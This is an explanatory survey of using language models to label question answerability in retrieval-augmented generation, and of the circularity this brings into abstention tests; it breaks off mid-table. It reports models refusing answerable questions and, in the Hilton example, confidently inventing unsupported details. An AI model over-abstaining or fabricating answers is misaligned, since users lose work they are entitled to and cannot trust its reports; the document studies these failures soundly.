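# Language models as labellers of question answerability, and the circularity this can introduce into evaluations

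## What an answerability label is and what depends on it

An answerability label marks a question as answerable or unanswerable from the material supplied with it. Researchers need these labels to test whether a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text and generates new text, declines to answer when it lacks information. They can fault a model for answering only if they know that the material was insufficient. Language models increasingly assign these labels too, and they may make mistakes on the same questions as the model being tested.

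Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate the idea with a question about the web's "Page Not Found" error. The question assumes that the error code, 404, is named after a room that stored a central database of error messages, and asks which famous laboratory the room was in. One passage places Room 404 at CERN, the European nuclear research organisation. Another explains that a 404 error means a server cannot find a page, perhaps because someone mistyped the address or moved the page. Both passages are on topic, but only the one about CERN contains the answer.

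Cases like this often come up in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search system fetches documents and passes them to a language model along with the user's question. The search results don't show whether the answer is missing. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) points out that a semantic search always returns its best-matching passages, even when the answer lies outside its index. The supplied information, usually called the context, can also be a single paragraph or the statement of a mathematics problem. The context is sufficient, and the question answerable, if the context contains what a definite answer requires.

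### The definition and its hard cases

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the formal definition. A question Q and a context C form a pair (Q, C) that has sufficient context if and only if there is some answer A′ that is plausible for Q given the information in C. A plausible answer must be the right kind of answer, but it need not be true. If Q asks for a birthplace, for example, A′ has to be a location. The paper adds in prose that the answer must be definitive, and that a context is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Without this addition, the formula could be read loosely to accept any passage that permits a decent guess.

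Under this definition, a labeller needs only the question and the context, so the method also works on a live system, where nobody has written out the correct answers beforehand. Because the label doesn't depend on the correct answer, a context can be sufficient even if it is false. If a passage clearly gives the wrong date and nothing else in the context contradicts it, the label is "sufficient".

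Joren and colleagues also count a context as sufficient when the reader must combine facts from it, in up to four steps of inference, but the reader may not invent the links between them. A context that says Bob's mother was born in New York does not show where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also says that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. An ambiguous question is answerable if the context both resolves the ambiguity and answers the resolved question. For example, if someone asks what sport Mia plays, a text that describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball is sufficient, because it has an answer for whichever Mia the person meant.

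Ambiguity in the context makes answerability harder to label. "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because there is a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, Joren and colleagues count it as sufficient, since no train runs from Texas to France. But the text doesn't state that last fact, so the labeller has to supply it. Their definition also makes a context insufficient when the question requires specialised knowledge that the context lacks, so someone has to decide where common knowledge ends. This is particularly hard for a language model because it has stored so much knowledge in training.

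Human readers would not all draw the line between sufficient and insufficient text in the same place either. *Knowing What's Missing* (Jain and Garimella, 2025) describes sufficiency as a spectrum from pragmatic inference to literal matching. In one of its examples, the text says that Metallica's 2004 earnings rose to $43.1 million thanks to a tour, and the question is how much the band earned from the tour. The benchmark labels the text "sufficient". A model that labelled the case twice called the text sufficient once and insufficient once, giving as its reason for the second label that the figure covered all of the band's earnings. In another example, a chief executive has announced that he or she will resign "next year", and the question is when the resignation will happen. Jain and Garimella's checking model accepted "next year" as an answer, but the benchmark required a precise date.

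When the checking model was then told to reject inferences and demand explicit matches, its accuracy rose from 57.6% to 90.2% on FaithEval, a benchmark of passages that lack the specific fact the question asks for. The questions and passages had not changed. Some disagreement between labellers is therefore about how strict to be, and more careful reading will not remove it.

### Relevance, support and the ability to answer

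*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* (2026) distinguishes the relevance of a single item from the sufficiency of a whole collection. The distinction comes from evidence law, where an exhibit is relevant if it bears on a fact that matters, and the record is sufficient if a reasonable fact-finder could reach the finding from everything in it. The paper's example concerns the delivery of a camera accessory. The order of 5 February is relevant, and so are other notes about photography, but nobody can derive "five days" until the record also includes the arrival on 10 February. A search system that ranks passages one at a time by relevance can therefore fill a context with relevant material and still leave out the fact needed to answer the question.

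To judge support, or entailment, a labeller needs an answer to check. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, define support by whether a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the source and s the statement. To judge sufficiency, a labeller does not need a given answer, because a context is sufficient if it supports some answer to the question. A sufficient context may therefore fail to support the reference answer. Joren and colleagues mention namesakes, where the reference answer concerns one person and the passage describes another of the same name but still answers the question.

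*Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026), an audit of question answering on Mexican financial regulation, observes that automatic checks of whether a response is consistent with its context measure something close to support, not whether the context contained the answer. For example, if a question asks for the name of a laboratory and the context is a passage about missing pages, a response explaining that a 404 error signals a missing page is consistent with the context but does not answer the question.

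Finally, Chen and colleagues insist that sufficiency depends on the question and the passages, not on who reads them, so it differs from a particular model's ability to answer correctly. A model can answer wrongly when the context is sufficient and correctly when it is insufficient. On 115 cases that people had labelled, Joren and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024, gave wrong answers in 14.3% of the sufficient cases, while OpenAI's GPT-4o gave correct answers in 23.1% of the insufficient ones. On larger benchmarks, where a model had assigned the labels, leading models of the time answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient.

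A question is guessable if a model can often answer it correctly even though the context is insufficient. A model that assigns labels may mistake a guessable question for an answerable one. Models can answer such questions partly because of stored knowledge, meaning what they learned in training. Researchers look for stored knowledge with a closed-book test, asking the question without the context. Luck also contributes, since a blind guess has an even chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the United States will see a total eclipse this year.

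### How the label enters a score

The usual rule is that a model should answer when the context is sufficient and abstain when it is not. Abstention covers more than "I don't know". Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, a collection of 20 datasets, also count responses that express uncertainty or point out which part of a question has no answer. Label and behaviour together give four outcomes, with a letter for the number of cases in each:

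| | Tested model answers | Tested model abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Label: sufficient** | Right behaviour; the answer itself may still be wrong (a) | Over-abstention (b) |
| **Label: insufficient** | Failure to abstain (c) | Right behaviour (d) |

The common scores are ratios of these counts:

- Abstention recall = d / (c + d), the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains.
- Over-abstention rate = b / (a + b), the share of answerable questions on which it abstains.
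- Abstention precision = d / (b + d), the share of its abstentions that were appropriate.

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) uses recall and over-abstention as defined here. But the survey *Know Your Limits* (2024) adds wrong answers to answerable questions to the denominator of recall, which in effect counts them as cases where the model should have abstained.

The cell for failure to abstain is more disputed because some of the answers in it are true. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension benchmark in which abstaining on an unanswerable question scores 1 and any other response scores 0. *Know Your Limits* likewise has no category for a correct answer where abstention is due. Joren and colleagues are less strict. They allow an ideal model to combine the context with its stored knowledge, and they report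 correct answers on insufficient context as correct, although they instructed the models to rely solely on the search results. Either policy is defensible, but a model that follows one will be rated poorly under the other.

Whichever policy applies, the label determines how a response is scored. Chen and colleagues told twelve open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the insufficient cases, and refused up to 29.7% of the sufficient ones. The labels determine which cases each percentage covers, so if a label is wrong, the model gets credit for a mistake or blame for good behaviour.

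Kochergin and Konovalov (2026) give an example of this in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*. A user asks why glucose meters do not pick up other sugars. The search system finds a document explaining that the meters rely on an enzyme specific to D-glucose, but the document is missing from the benchmark's official list of relevant texts. If evaluators infer sufficiency from that list, they assign the label "insufficient" and grade a model as right for abstaining and wrong for giving the correct explanation. If they go by the document's content, both grades flip. Across the study, 75 of 258 comparisons between systems or conditions changed sign or statistical significance when content-based labels replaced list-based ones.

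### Who assigns the label

Language models produced the content-based labels in that study, mainly because there were so many contexts to label. Each search system retrieves its own documents for each question, so each system needs its own set of labels. With 858 conversation turns, four search systems and one set of official documents, Kochergin and Konovalov had 4,290 contexts to label. They call labelling every context of every system by hand infeasible.

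Cost and text length add to the difficulty. Rajpurkar and colleagues paid crowdworkers $10.50 an hour to write questions that a given paragraph could not answer, and each paragraph took about seven minutes. *Sufficient Context*, a set of conference slides by Rashtchian, Joren and colleagues (2025), pairs a context of about 500,000 characters, roughly the length of a novel, with the question of how many Nobel Peace Prize laureates have been assassinated. The labelling model returned "true" and named Martin Luther King Jr., Anwar El-Sadat and Yitzhak Rabin. A person would have needed days to check the whole text, but a well-informed model could have named all three without reading any of it.

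People can still label answerability, and *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) deliberately takes its sufficiency labels from annotators instead of an automatic rater. Evaluators can also delete the needed fact from an answerable case, so that they know the label from how the case was made. However, *SELD* (2026) cites a manual check of MuSiQue, a benchmark built this way, in which only 45 of 50 cases agreed with the official label.

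An evaluation with automatic labels can involve language models in three jobs:

- The labelling model reads the question and the context and decides whether the context is sufficient. It does not see the response that the evaluators will score.
- The tested model reads the same question and context, and answers or abstains.
- The response judge reads the tested model's response and decides whether it is an abstention and, if not, whether it is correct.

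In the table, an error by the labelling model puts a case in the wrong row, and an error by the response judge about abstention puts it in the wrong column. AbstentionBench has a response judge but takes its labels from the datasets. Kirichenko and colleagues use Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model from Meta, as the judge, and it was right on 88% of a human-annotated sample. That figure is not evidence about the labels' accuracy, because labels can be wrong even when the judge classifies every response correctly.

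One model can do several of these jobs. In the study by Joren and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro was both the labelling model and one of the tested models, and Rashtchian and Juan add that Gemini also graded the responses. This risks circularity, where the standard of correctness has the same source of error as the models being tested.

### Measuring a labeller's errors

Researchers evaluate a labelling model by comparing its labels with gold labels, which they treat as correct and which usually come from people. The rate of agreement can overstate how good the model is. If 90% of the cases in a test set are sufficient, a model that labels every case sufficient agrees with the gold labels 90% of the time without identifying any of the insufficient cases.

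Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases on which two labellers agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random but used each label as often as before. Perfect agreement gives κ = 1 and chance-level agreement gives κ = 0. The model that calls everything sufficient scores 0.

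In *SkillPager* (2026), which describes a method for selecting the relevant parts of an AI agent's instructions, a labelling model and human annotators judged the same 96 pairs of query and context and agreed on 79 of them (82.29%). The sample contained equal numbers of the model's two labels, so the agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is 0.5 regardless of how the annotators divided theirs. This gives κ = (0.8229 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.646.

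Kappa treats both kinds of disagreement alike, and for abstention tests the direction matters. The false-sufficient rate isolates the error of finding an answer where there is none:

false-sufficient rate = truly insufficient cases labelled sufficient / all truly insufficient cases

Suppose people label 48 cases sufficient and 48 insufficient, and a labelling model disagrees with them on 17 of the 96. If all 17 are insufficient cases that the model called sufficient, its false-sufficient rate is 17/48, about 35%. If all 17 are sufficient cases that it called insufficient, the rate is zero, but kappa is 0.646 either way.

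## How a language model is asked to label sufficiency

Researchers can get a sufficiency label from a language model by asking for it directly, having the model attempt the question, giving it the correct answer to compare with the context, or asking it what is missing. These methods produce different errors, so two evaluators who use different methods can get different labels from the same model on the same cases.

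*S2G-RAG* (Li, Zou and colleagues, 2026) discusses the question "In which country was the director of *Home Alone* born?" Suppose a search returns a passage that names the director, Chris Columbus, but contains nothing about his birth. The context is insufficient, but many models will have learned in training that Columbus was born in the United States, so the question is also guessable.

### Asking for the label directly

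The simplest procedure gives the model a question and a context and asks for a yes or a no. Ji, Gu and colleagues (2024) used this procedure in *ANAH* while building a dataset of hallucinations, which are false or unsupported statements in a model's output. They generated questions from reference documents and had GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, judge whether those documents alone were enough to answer each question. They chose sources that developers widely use as training data, such as Wikipedia, so GPT-3.5 had probably already learned much of the material.

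Joren and colleagues wrote a more elaborate prompt for Gemini 1.5 Pro. They call a model in this role an autorater. The procedure has five steps:

1. The model receives the question, the context and a date on which to assume that someone asked the question, because some answers change over time.
2. The prompt defines the label as 1 if the context is sufficient to infer the answer and 0 if it is not.
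3. The model lists the smaller questions it would need to settle, including questions about hidden assumptions and any arithmetic.
4. It answers these smaller questions one by one.
5. It writes an explanation, and only then the label.

In the prompt's one worked example, the question is in what year the publisher of *Roald Dahl's Guide to Railway Safety* ceased to exist. According to the context, the British Railways Board published the booklet and operated from 1963 to 2001. The sample explanation combines these facts to reach 2001 and gives the label 1. This teaches the labelling model to join facts from different sentences and to accept a small inference, since a body could stop operating in one year and be dissolved in another. The prompt has no example of an insufficient context, but Gemini still agreed with human labels more often with the worked example than without it.

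The model should split the *Home Alone* question into who directed the film and where that person was born. The context answers the first question but not the second, so the label should be 0. In step 4, Joren and colleagues tell the model to answer the smaller questions but do not tell it to ignore its stored knowledge, so it may use that knowledge to answer the second. If it writes that Columbus was born in the United States, the reasoning looks complete and the label becomes 1.

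Li and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to produce training labels for a smaller, weaker model, which was learning to decide after each round of searching whether a system had enough information to answer. They told GPT-4o-mini to label a context insufficient if it did not clearly support a correct answer, "Even if you personally know the correct answer from world knowledge". They gave the small model a shorter prompt, with the question of whether the context alone is enough, so it has to learn the stricter standard from the training labels.

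Li and colleagues also checked the labels against the benchmarks' lists of the Wikipedia pages each question requires. They discarded cases where GPT-4o-mini's label plainly conflicted with whether the search had found all of those pages, and kept 2,804 labelled contexts, about half of them sufficient. The check is rough because their system passes on only selected sentences from each page. A search can find the page about Columbus, for example, while the system leaves out the sentence about his birthplace.

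### Splitting a long context

Some labelling models can't process a whole context at once. Joren and colleagues also tested FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter model trained to grade text. They split each context into chunks of 1,600 tokens (words or word fragments) and used FLAMe to label each chunk as sufficient or not. If any chunk was labelled sufficient, they labelled the whole context sufficient.

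Labelling each chunk separately fails when the necessary facts are in different chunks. Suppose one chunk names Columbus as the director of *Home Alone*, and another gives his country of birth without mentioning the film. Neither chunk is sufficient alone, so the context gets the label "insufficient", although the two chunks together answer the question. The delivery question in *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency* has the same structure, with the order date in one record and the arrival date in another.

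A model that already knows who directed *Home Alone* might accept the second chunk. The label for the whole context would then be right, but only because the model supplied the missing link from memory. On another question, the same behaviour would lead it to label an insufficient context "sufficient".

Splitting also gives the model more chances to accept an insufficient context. A context of 6,000 tokens, the limit Joren and colleagues set for their main analyses, makes four chunks. If the model wrongly accepts 5% of insufficient chunks and its errors are independent, it will accept 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%, of contexts in which every chunk is insufficient. The real figure is probably lower, because the model gets the same question each time and its errors are therefore likely to be correlated. The rule can also miss contradictions between chunks. If one chunk gives a clear answer and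 another contradicts it, the context is insufficient under the definition, but the first chunk is enough for the label "sufficient".

The FLAMe prompt printed in the paper has its two definitions swapped, so that "sufficient" means the documents are not sufficient. This is probably a misprint, because FLAMe agreed with most of the human labels, and a model that followed the swapped definitions would have disagreed with most of them.

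Evaluators can cut off the end of a long context instead of splitting it. When Joren and colleagues raised the context limit from 6,000 to 10,000 tokens, the share of cases that their autorater labelled sufficient hardly changed. But the label applies only to the shortened text, so the tested model has to receive the same text.

### Letting the model answer first

Evaluators can also infer the label from a model's attempt to answer. Jain and Garimella adapted this procedure from MIGRES, a 2024 method that uses a model's description of missing information to guide further searches. They give the model the question and the context and tell it to answer from the information provided. If it cannot, it must reply "unanswerable" and summarise what is missing. They label the context "insufficient" if the model gives that reply and "sufficient" otherwise.

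On the *Home Alone* question, the model should reply that the question is unanswerable, because the passage does not give Columbus's country of birth. If it replies "the United States" instead, the evaluators record the context as sufficient. Checking the answer would not reveal the mistake, because the answer is true.

An answer can have this effect even if it is untrue. In one of Jain and Garimella's cases, the question is whether Hilton will expand its NoMad hotel brand internationally as quickly as it expanded two other brands. The context describes how Hilton acquired a majority stake in the company behind NoMad, but it has no expansion plans or timelines to compare. The model confidently answered yes, cited Hilton's network of 6,100 hotels and named executives who do not appear in the context. Under the answer-first rule, the context therefore counted as sufficient.

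A model may also make the opposite error and label a context "insufficient" although the answer is there, because it overlooked a fact in a long document or abstained out of caution. Either way, the label depends on how well the model answers questions and how readily it abstains, which an abstention test is supposed to measure. If evaluators test the same model that produced the labels, its failures to abstain become "sufficient" labels, and the test counts those failures as correct behaviour.

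*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (2026) adopts a version of this dependence on purpose. A model answers the same question with the same context many times, and a grader compares each answer with the correct one. The measure of sufficiency is the model's probability of success:

p*(x) = Pr[g(ŷ, y*) = 1]

Here x is the question together with the context, ŷ is a sampled answer, y* is the correct answer, and g equals 1 when the grader accepts ŷ. If a model outputs "the United States" in nine out of ten attempts at the *Home Alone* question, the passage about Columbus scores 0.9 for that model. The same passage might score 0.2 for another model.

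This makes sense for the paper's purpose, which is to predict whether a particular model should answer now or look for more information. It does not suit an abstention test, because the labels would differ between tested models and a guessable question would score as highly as an answerable one.

### Checking the context against a known answer

Evaluators who already have the correct answer can look for it in the context. Joren and colleagues tried this with a plain string match, which labels a context sufficient if it contains the exact words of a correct answer. But the words may be there for another reason. A passage about when *Home Alone* opened in the United States contains the right answer to the question about Columbus's birth, but no information about his birth. String matching can also miss an answer written in a different format. When Joren and colleagues used it to grade responses,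 it rejected "August 13, 1896" because the reference answer was "13 August 1896".

An entailment model can handle some of these cases because it is trained to judge whether one text supports another. Joren and colleagues used one called TRUE-NLI, which estimates the probability that each chunk of the context supports the correct answer. They labelled the context sufficient if the highest of these probabilities was above 0.05. This method again treats chunks separately, so it has difficulty with facts that are spread across them. They chose the 0.05 threshold because it gave the best result on their human-labelled cases, and then tested TRUE-NLI on those same cases, so its result is probably somewhat better than it would be on new ones.

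General language models can do the same job when given the correct answer. In *Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*, which tests how AI agents search records of past conversations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each read the question, the correct answer and the retrieved records. They aren't told which search method found the records or what the agent answered. They must label the records sufficient only if the records support the complete answer without outside knowledge, and they may also choose "uncertain". A third model settles disagreements. Cases with a final label of "uncertain" are excluded from the reported rate.

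Commercial software offers similar checks. Azure's documentation page *检索充分性评估* ("retrieval sufficiency evaluation") describes a judge built into MLflow, a toolkit for tracking and evaluating AI applications. The user has to supply either the expected response or a list of expected facts, so the judge is of little use on a live system.

A labelling model that is given the correct answer doesn't have to guess it and can check whether each part of it has support. But because the model already has the conclusion, it may be more likely to accept a weak step in the reasoning that leads there. None of the versions described here tests for this.

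In *SURE-RAG* (2026), a verifier reads the question, a candidate answer that may be wrong, and the retrieved passages, and chooses between "supported", "refuted" and "insufficient". It combines its judgements of individual passages into one decision about the whole set. The system may give the answer only if the verifier chooses "supported". The context can be sufficient whether the label is "supported" or "refuted", because passages that refute a wrong answer may contain everything needed for the right one.

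### Naming a gap and then looking for it

Jain and Garimella's own procedure starts from the idea that a claim about missing information is easier to check than a bare yes or no. They call it identify-then-verify, and it uses two language models:

1. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reads the question and the context and states what information is missing. It does this five times, with some randomness in the output (a temperature of 0.5) so that the statements can differ.
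2. An embedding model converts each statement into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers.
3. The program selects the most central statement, the one whose embedding is on average most similar to the other four.
4. GPT-4o receives this statement and the original context, and checks whether the supposedly missing information is there after all.
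5. If GPT-4o finds it, the label is "sufficient". If not, the label is "insufficient".

With eᵢ as the embedding of statement i, the selection in step 3 maximises

sᵢ = ¼ Σ cos(eᵢ, eⱼ), summed over the other four statements j,

where cos is cosine similarity, a standard measure of how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. A majority vote would not work here, because "the year isn't mentioned" and "the date is missing" are different strings with much the same meaning. If the statements are too unlike one another for any of them to represent the group, the procedure can fall back on "insufficient".

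Using five statements is a compromise between stability and cost. Jain and Garimella counted how often repeated runs gave conflicting judgements on the same case. The rate rose most sharply between one run and two and levelled off after four.

Suppose four of the five statements about the *Home Alone* passage say, in different words, that Columbus's birthplace is missing, and the fifth wrongly says that the director's name is missing. The program selects one of the four because they are similar to one another. GPT-4o looks for the birthplace and does not find it, so the label is correctly "insufficient".

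Suppose that three of the five statements wrongly list the name as missing. The selected statement will probably be one of those three. GPT-4o then finds "Chris Columbus" in the passage, and the label becomes "sufficient" although the birthplace is still missing. Jain and Garimella note that a single statement can list several gaps. For the Hilton question, the selected statement mentioned the strategy for NoMad, possible obstacles and the timelines of the other two brands. This reduces the risk of overlooking a real gap, but the verifier then has to decide what to do when it finds only some of the items.

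The verifier's instructions also matter. By default, GPT-4o may accept synonyms, paraphrases and reasonable inferences as evidence that the information is present. If the passage called Columbus "an American filmmaker", it might accept this as evidence that he was born in the United States, although people born elsewhere can be American. Another question asked who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The benchmark's creators had removed the statement that the government owns them. The remaining text described private and public companies that operate trains, and the verifier inferred that these companies probably owned the lines too.

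The stricter instructions that Jain and Garimella used on FaithEval change only step 4. The first model still produces the same kind of statements, so evaluators can adjust how much inference they allow without changing the rest of the procedure. But the first model may still fail to identify a gap because its stored knowledge includes the missing fact, and the verifier may treat a stored fact as if it were in the text.

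### Grades, turning points and parts

A yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a context that lacks one date from a context about the wrong subject. Some researchers therefore ask for a score. In *MM-BRIGHT* (2026), a benchmark for searches that combine text and images, GPT-4o is given the correct answer and rates the sufficiency of the evidence from 1 to 5. It rates usefulness separately.

A middling score is often ambiguous. In *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026), a model scores research papers from 0.0 to 1.0 on whether they are enough to support or refute a scientific claim. Decisive evidence in either direction gets 1.0, and irrelevant evidence gets 0.0. Scores in between cover evidence that is partly relevant, inconclusive, or good but conflicting, so a 0.5 could mean any of these. The evaluator also has to choose a cut-off to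 compute abstention recall or the over-abstention rate, and a lower cut-off will label more contexts sufficient.

When information arrives bit by bit, a labelling model can mark the point at which there is enough. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) does this for medical cases, each with ten possible diagnoses and an average of 25.6 pieces of evidence in a fixed order. Three models independently mark the earliest point at which the evidence singles out the correct diagnosis, and a fourth checks the proposed point. The average position is 21.3. Every stage before the point can then be labelled insufficient and every stage from it onward sufficient, provided that later evidence never makes the diagnosis uncertain again.

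Other procedures label individual parts of a context or question. For *MATRI* (2026), a maternal health assistant, a model labels each retrieved chunk "direct" if it bears on the answer, "related" if it is on topic but insufficient, or "irrelevant". The questions in this benchmark need evidence from several chunks, 6.5 on average. One "direct" chunk is therefore not evidence that the context is sufficient. To judge that, the evaluator would need to know which chunks are needed together.

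Li and colleagues label the parts of the question instead. When their small model labels a context insufficient, it must also fill in a form for each gap, giving the kind of information, the person or thing it concerns (the target), the missing attribute and a short description. For the *Home Alone* passage, it might enter Chris Columbus as the target and country of birth as the attribute. The system turns these entries into its next search. A reviewer can also see what the model marked as missing, which a yes-or-no label would not show.

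*PRIME* (2026) divides the question further, using a system in which AI agents review public records. A program lists the facts that each conclusion requires, and a gate blocks the conclusion until the system has recorded checks that establish those facts. In the paper's tests, this prevented unsupported conclusions when the checks followed fixed rules. Unsupported conclusions returned when a language model had to judge some of the facts from text, because the gate also accepts wrong judgements. In a test of 240 tasks, the rate of unsupported conclusions was 4.6%. It fell to 0.8% when the system required a second, agreeing judgement, but the agents also reached slightly fewer useful conclusions. Dividing the question makes mistakes easier to locate, but someone or something still has to judge each part correctly.

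Some test sets have more than two kinds of context. *SURE-RAG*'s has five: full evidence, partial evidence, insufficient evidence that is hard to recognise, irrelevant evidence, and evidence that refutes the candidate answer. *SURE-RAG* warns that constructed cases like these can contain shortcuts, for example if the length of the text reveals the label. Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (2026), which *PRIME* cites, concerns whether models' decisions to answer or abstain fit the evidence.

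### What the labelling model sees

All of these procedures use the question and the context. They differ in whether the labelling model also sees an answer:

| Procedure | Answer shown to the labelling model | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct label (Joren and colleagues; Li and colleagues) | Neither the correct answer nor a tested model's response | Yes or no; in Li and colleagues' version, also a list of gaps |
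| Direct label by chunk (Joren and colleagues) | Neither | Yes if any chunk is accepted |
| Answer-first (MIGRES, as adapted by Jain and Garimella) | Neither; the model writes its own answer | An answer, or "unanswerable" |
| Identify-then-verify (Jain and Garimella) | Neither | A statement of what is missing, then yes or no |
| String match or entailment (Joren and colleagues) | The correct answer | Yes or no |
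| Judgement with the answer in view (*Relevance Is Not Sufficiency*) | The correct answer | Sufficient, insufficient or uncertain |
| Verification of a candidate answer (*SURE-RAG*) | A candidate answer, which can be a tested model's response | Supported, refuted or insufficient |

Whether the labelling model is given the reference answer matters most when a question has more than one defensible answer. One of Li and colleagues' test questions asks which national historic district is near a village in the town of Philipstown, New York. The reference answer is the Valhalla Highlands Historic District. The search didn't find it, but it found that the centre of Cold Spring, a village in Philipstown, is listed as the Cold Spring Historic District. A model given the reference answer should label this context insufficient, but a model without it could reasonably label the context sufficient, because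 the question is loosely worded and the context offers a plausible answer. Li and colleagues' small model still labelled it insufficient.

List-based labels, like those Kochergin and Konovalov replaced, need no language model. For one set of experiments in *The RAT*, von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026) counted a context as sufficient only if it contained every document on the benchmark's list. They then had GPT-4o-mini label contexts from the question and the retrieved text. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that combine facts from two Wikipedia passages, GPT-4o-mini labelled more contexts as sufficient than the list-based method did. In some of these cases, it may have used stored knowledge to supply facts missing from the context. In others, the list may have been incomplete, as it was for the question about glucose meters.

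## How closely the labels agree with human judgement

On HotpotQA, GPT-4o-mini's labels differed from labels based on a list of required documents. A person has to read the question and the context to find out which label is right. Most published comparisons between model labels and human judgement are small. In one test, a labelling model agreed with people on 93% of cases, but in some others the models matched fewer than 60% of the gold labels. Model mistakes explain only part of this difference, because people also disagree about how much information is enough, and some gold labels are wrong.

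### The 115-case test

Joren and colleagues compared five labelling methods with gold labels on 115 cases sampled from four question-answering benchmarks (PopQA, FreshQA, Natural Questions and EntityQuestions). They made the set difficult on purpose, so some questions require the labeller to combine several facts, and some contexts contain closely related material but not the answer. They assigned the gold labels themselves from the question and context, without using the reference answers or any model's responses.

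They published rates, from which one can work out the underlying counts. Precision here is the share of a method's "sufficient" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the truly sufficient cases that the method labels sufficient. For Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, precision and recall were both 0.935 and accuracy was 0.930. These rates fit a set of 62 sufficient and 53 insufficient cases on which Gemini made four errors of each kind, since 58/62 = 0.935 and (58 + 49)/115 = 0.930. The rates for the other four methods fit the same split:

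| Method | Correct "sufficient" | False "sufficient" | Correct "insufficient" | False "insufficient" | Accuracy | Kappa | False-sufficient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, one worked example | 58 | 4 | 49 | 4 | 93.0% | 0.86 | 7.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 54 | 7 | 46 | 8 | 87.0% | 0.74 | 13.2% |
| FLAMe, by chunk | 58 | 10 | 43 | 4 | 87.8% | 0.75 | 18.9% |
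| TRUE-NLI, given the correct answer | 45 | 3 | 50 | 17 | 82.6% | 0.66 | 5.7% |
| String match, given the correct answer | 47 | 7 | 46 | 15 | 80.9% | 0.62 | 13.2% |

The counts, kappas and false-sufficient rates are calculations from the published figures, and the models date from 2024 or earlier.

A kappa of 0.86 is high, but 53 insufficient cases are too few to estimate Gemini's false-sufficient rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval is about 87% to 96% for its accuracy and about 3% to 18% for its false-sufficient rate. On a benchmark with 1,000 insufficient cases, Gemini could therefore wrongly label between about 30 and 180 of them "sufficient".

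The table also shows why accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a labelling model for an abstention test. FLAMe's accuracy is only about five points below Gemini's, but its false-sufficient rate is two and a half times as high. It missed the same number of sufficient cases as Gemini and wrongly labelled six more insufficient cases as sufficient. This fits its labelling method, which counted a whole context as sufficient if FLAMe accepted a single chunk. TRUE-NLI is less accurate than FLAMe but has the lowest false-sufficient rate of the five. However, it needs to be given the correct answer, it missed 17 of the 62 sufficient cases, and the researchers chose its cut-off on the same cases used to test it.

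The same team wrote the definition, the prompt and the gold labels, so the 93% measures how well Gemini applied the team's definition to the team's sample. Other readers might have labelled some of the 115 cases differently.

### How often two people agree

*Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026) gives a human baseline from fact-checking, where a labeller decides whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or leaves it open. Two annotators chose among five labels for cases designed to have insufficient evidence, such as a scientific claim paired with a passage that shares its vocabulary but doesn't settle it. They agreed on 94.4% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.732.

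The two annotators agreed with each other slightly more often than Gemini agreed with the gold labels in the 115-case test, but their kappa is lower because nearly all of their cases were insufficient. The published figures imply that random labelling in the same proportions would have produced agreement about 79% of the time, compared with about 50% in the 115-case test. The two kappas therefore don't show that Gemini is more reliable than a person.

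Some researchers replace kappa with another statistic when one label dominates. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* uses Gwet's AC1 for its response judges, for this reason. AC1 has the same form as kappa but, for two labels, calculates chance agreement as

pₑ = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average share of cases to which the two labellers give one of the labels. Suppose each of two labellers calls 95 of 100 cases sufficient and 5 insufficient, and they agree on 92. Kappa is then only 0.16, because it puts chance agreement at 90.5%. AC1 puts chance agreement at 9.5% and comes out at 0.91.

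The higher figure is misleading for an abstention test. With these numbers, the labellers agree on 91 sufficient cases and one insufficient case. The first labeller called five cases insufficient, and the second called four of those sufficient. If the first labeller's labels are the gold labels, the second has a false-sufficient rate of 80%. Evaluators should therefore publish all four counts, whichever summary statistic they prefer.

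Qiu and colleagues' annotators also found mistakes in how the test cases were built. Of 250 cases that were supposed to be insufficient, 27 (10.8%) were actually supported, refuted, ambiguous or invalid. This is close to the one-in-ten error rate in the manual check of MuSiQue, so a labelling model that disagrees with gold labels of this kind is sometimes right.

### The same prompt on other data

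Jain and Garimella tested GPT-4o on eleven test sets using the direct-label prompt with its worked example. They ran the answer-first procedure and their own identify-then-verify procedure on the same cases. Where reference answers existed, they first removed the questions GPT-4o could answer correctly without the context. The table gives each procedure's accuracy against the gold labels.

| Test set | Direct label | Answer-first | Identify-then-verify |
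|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
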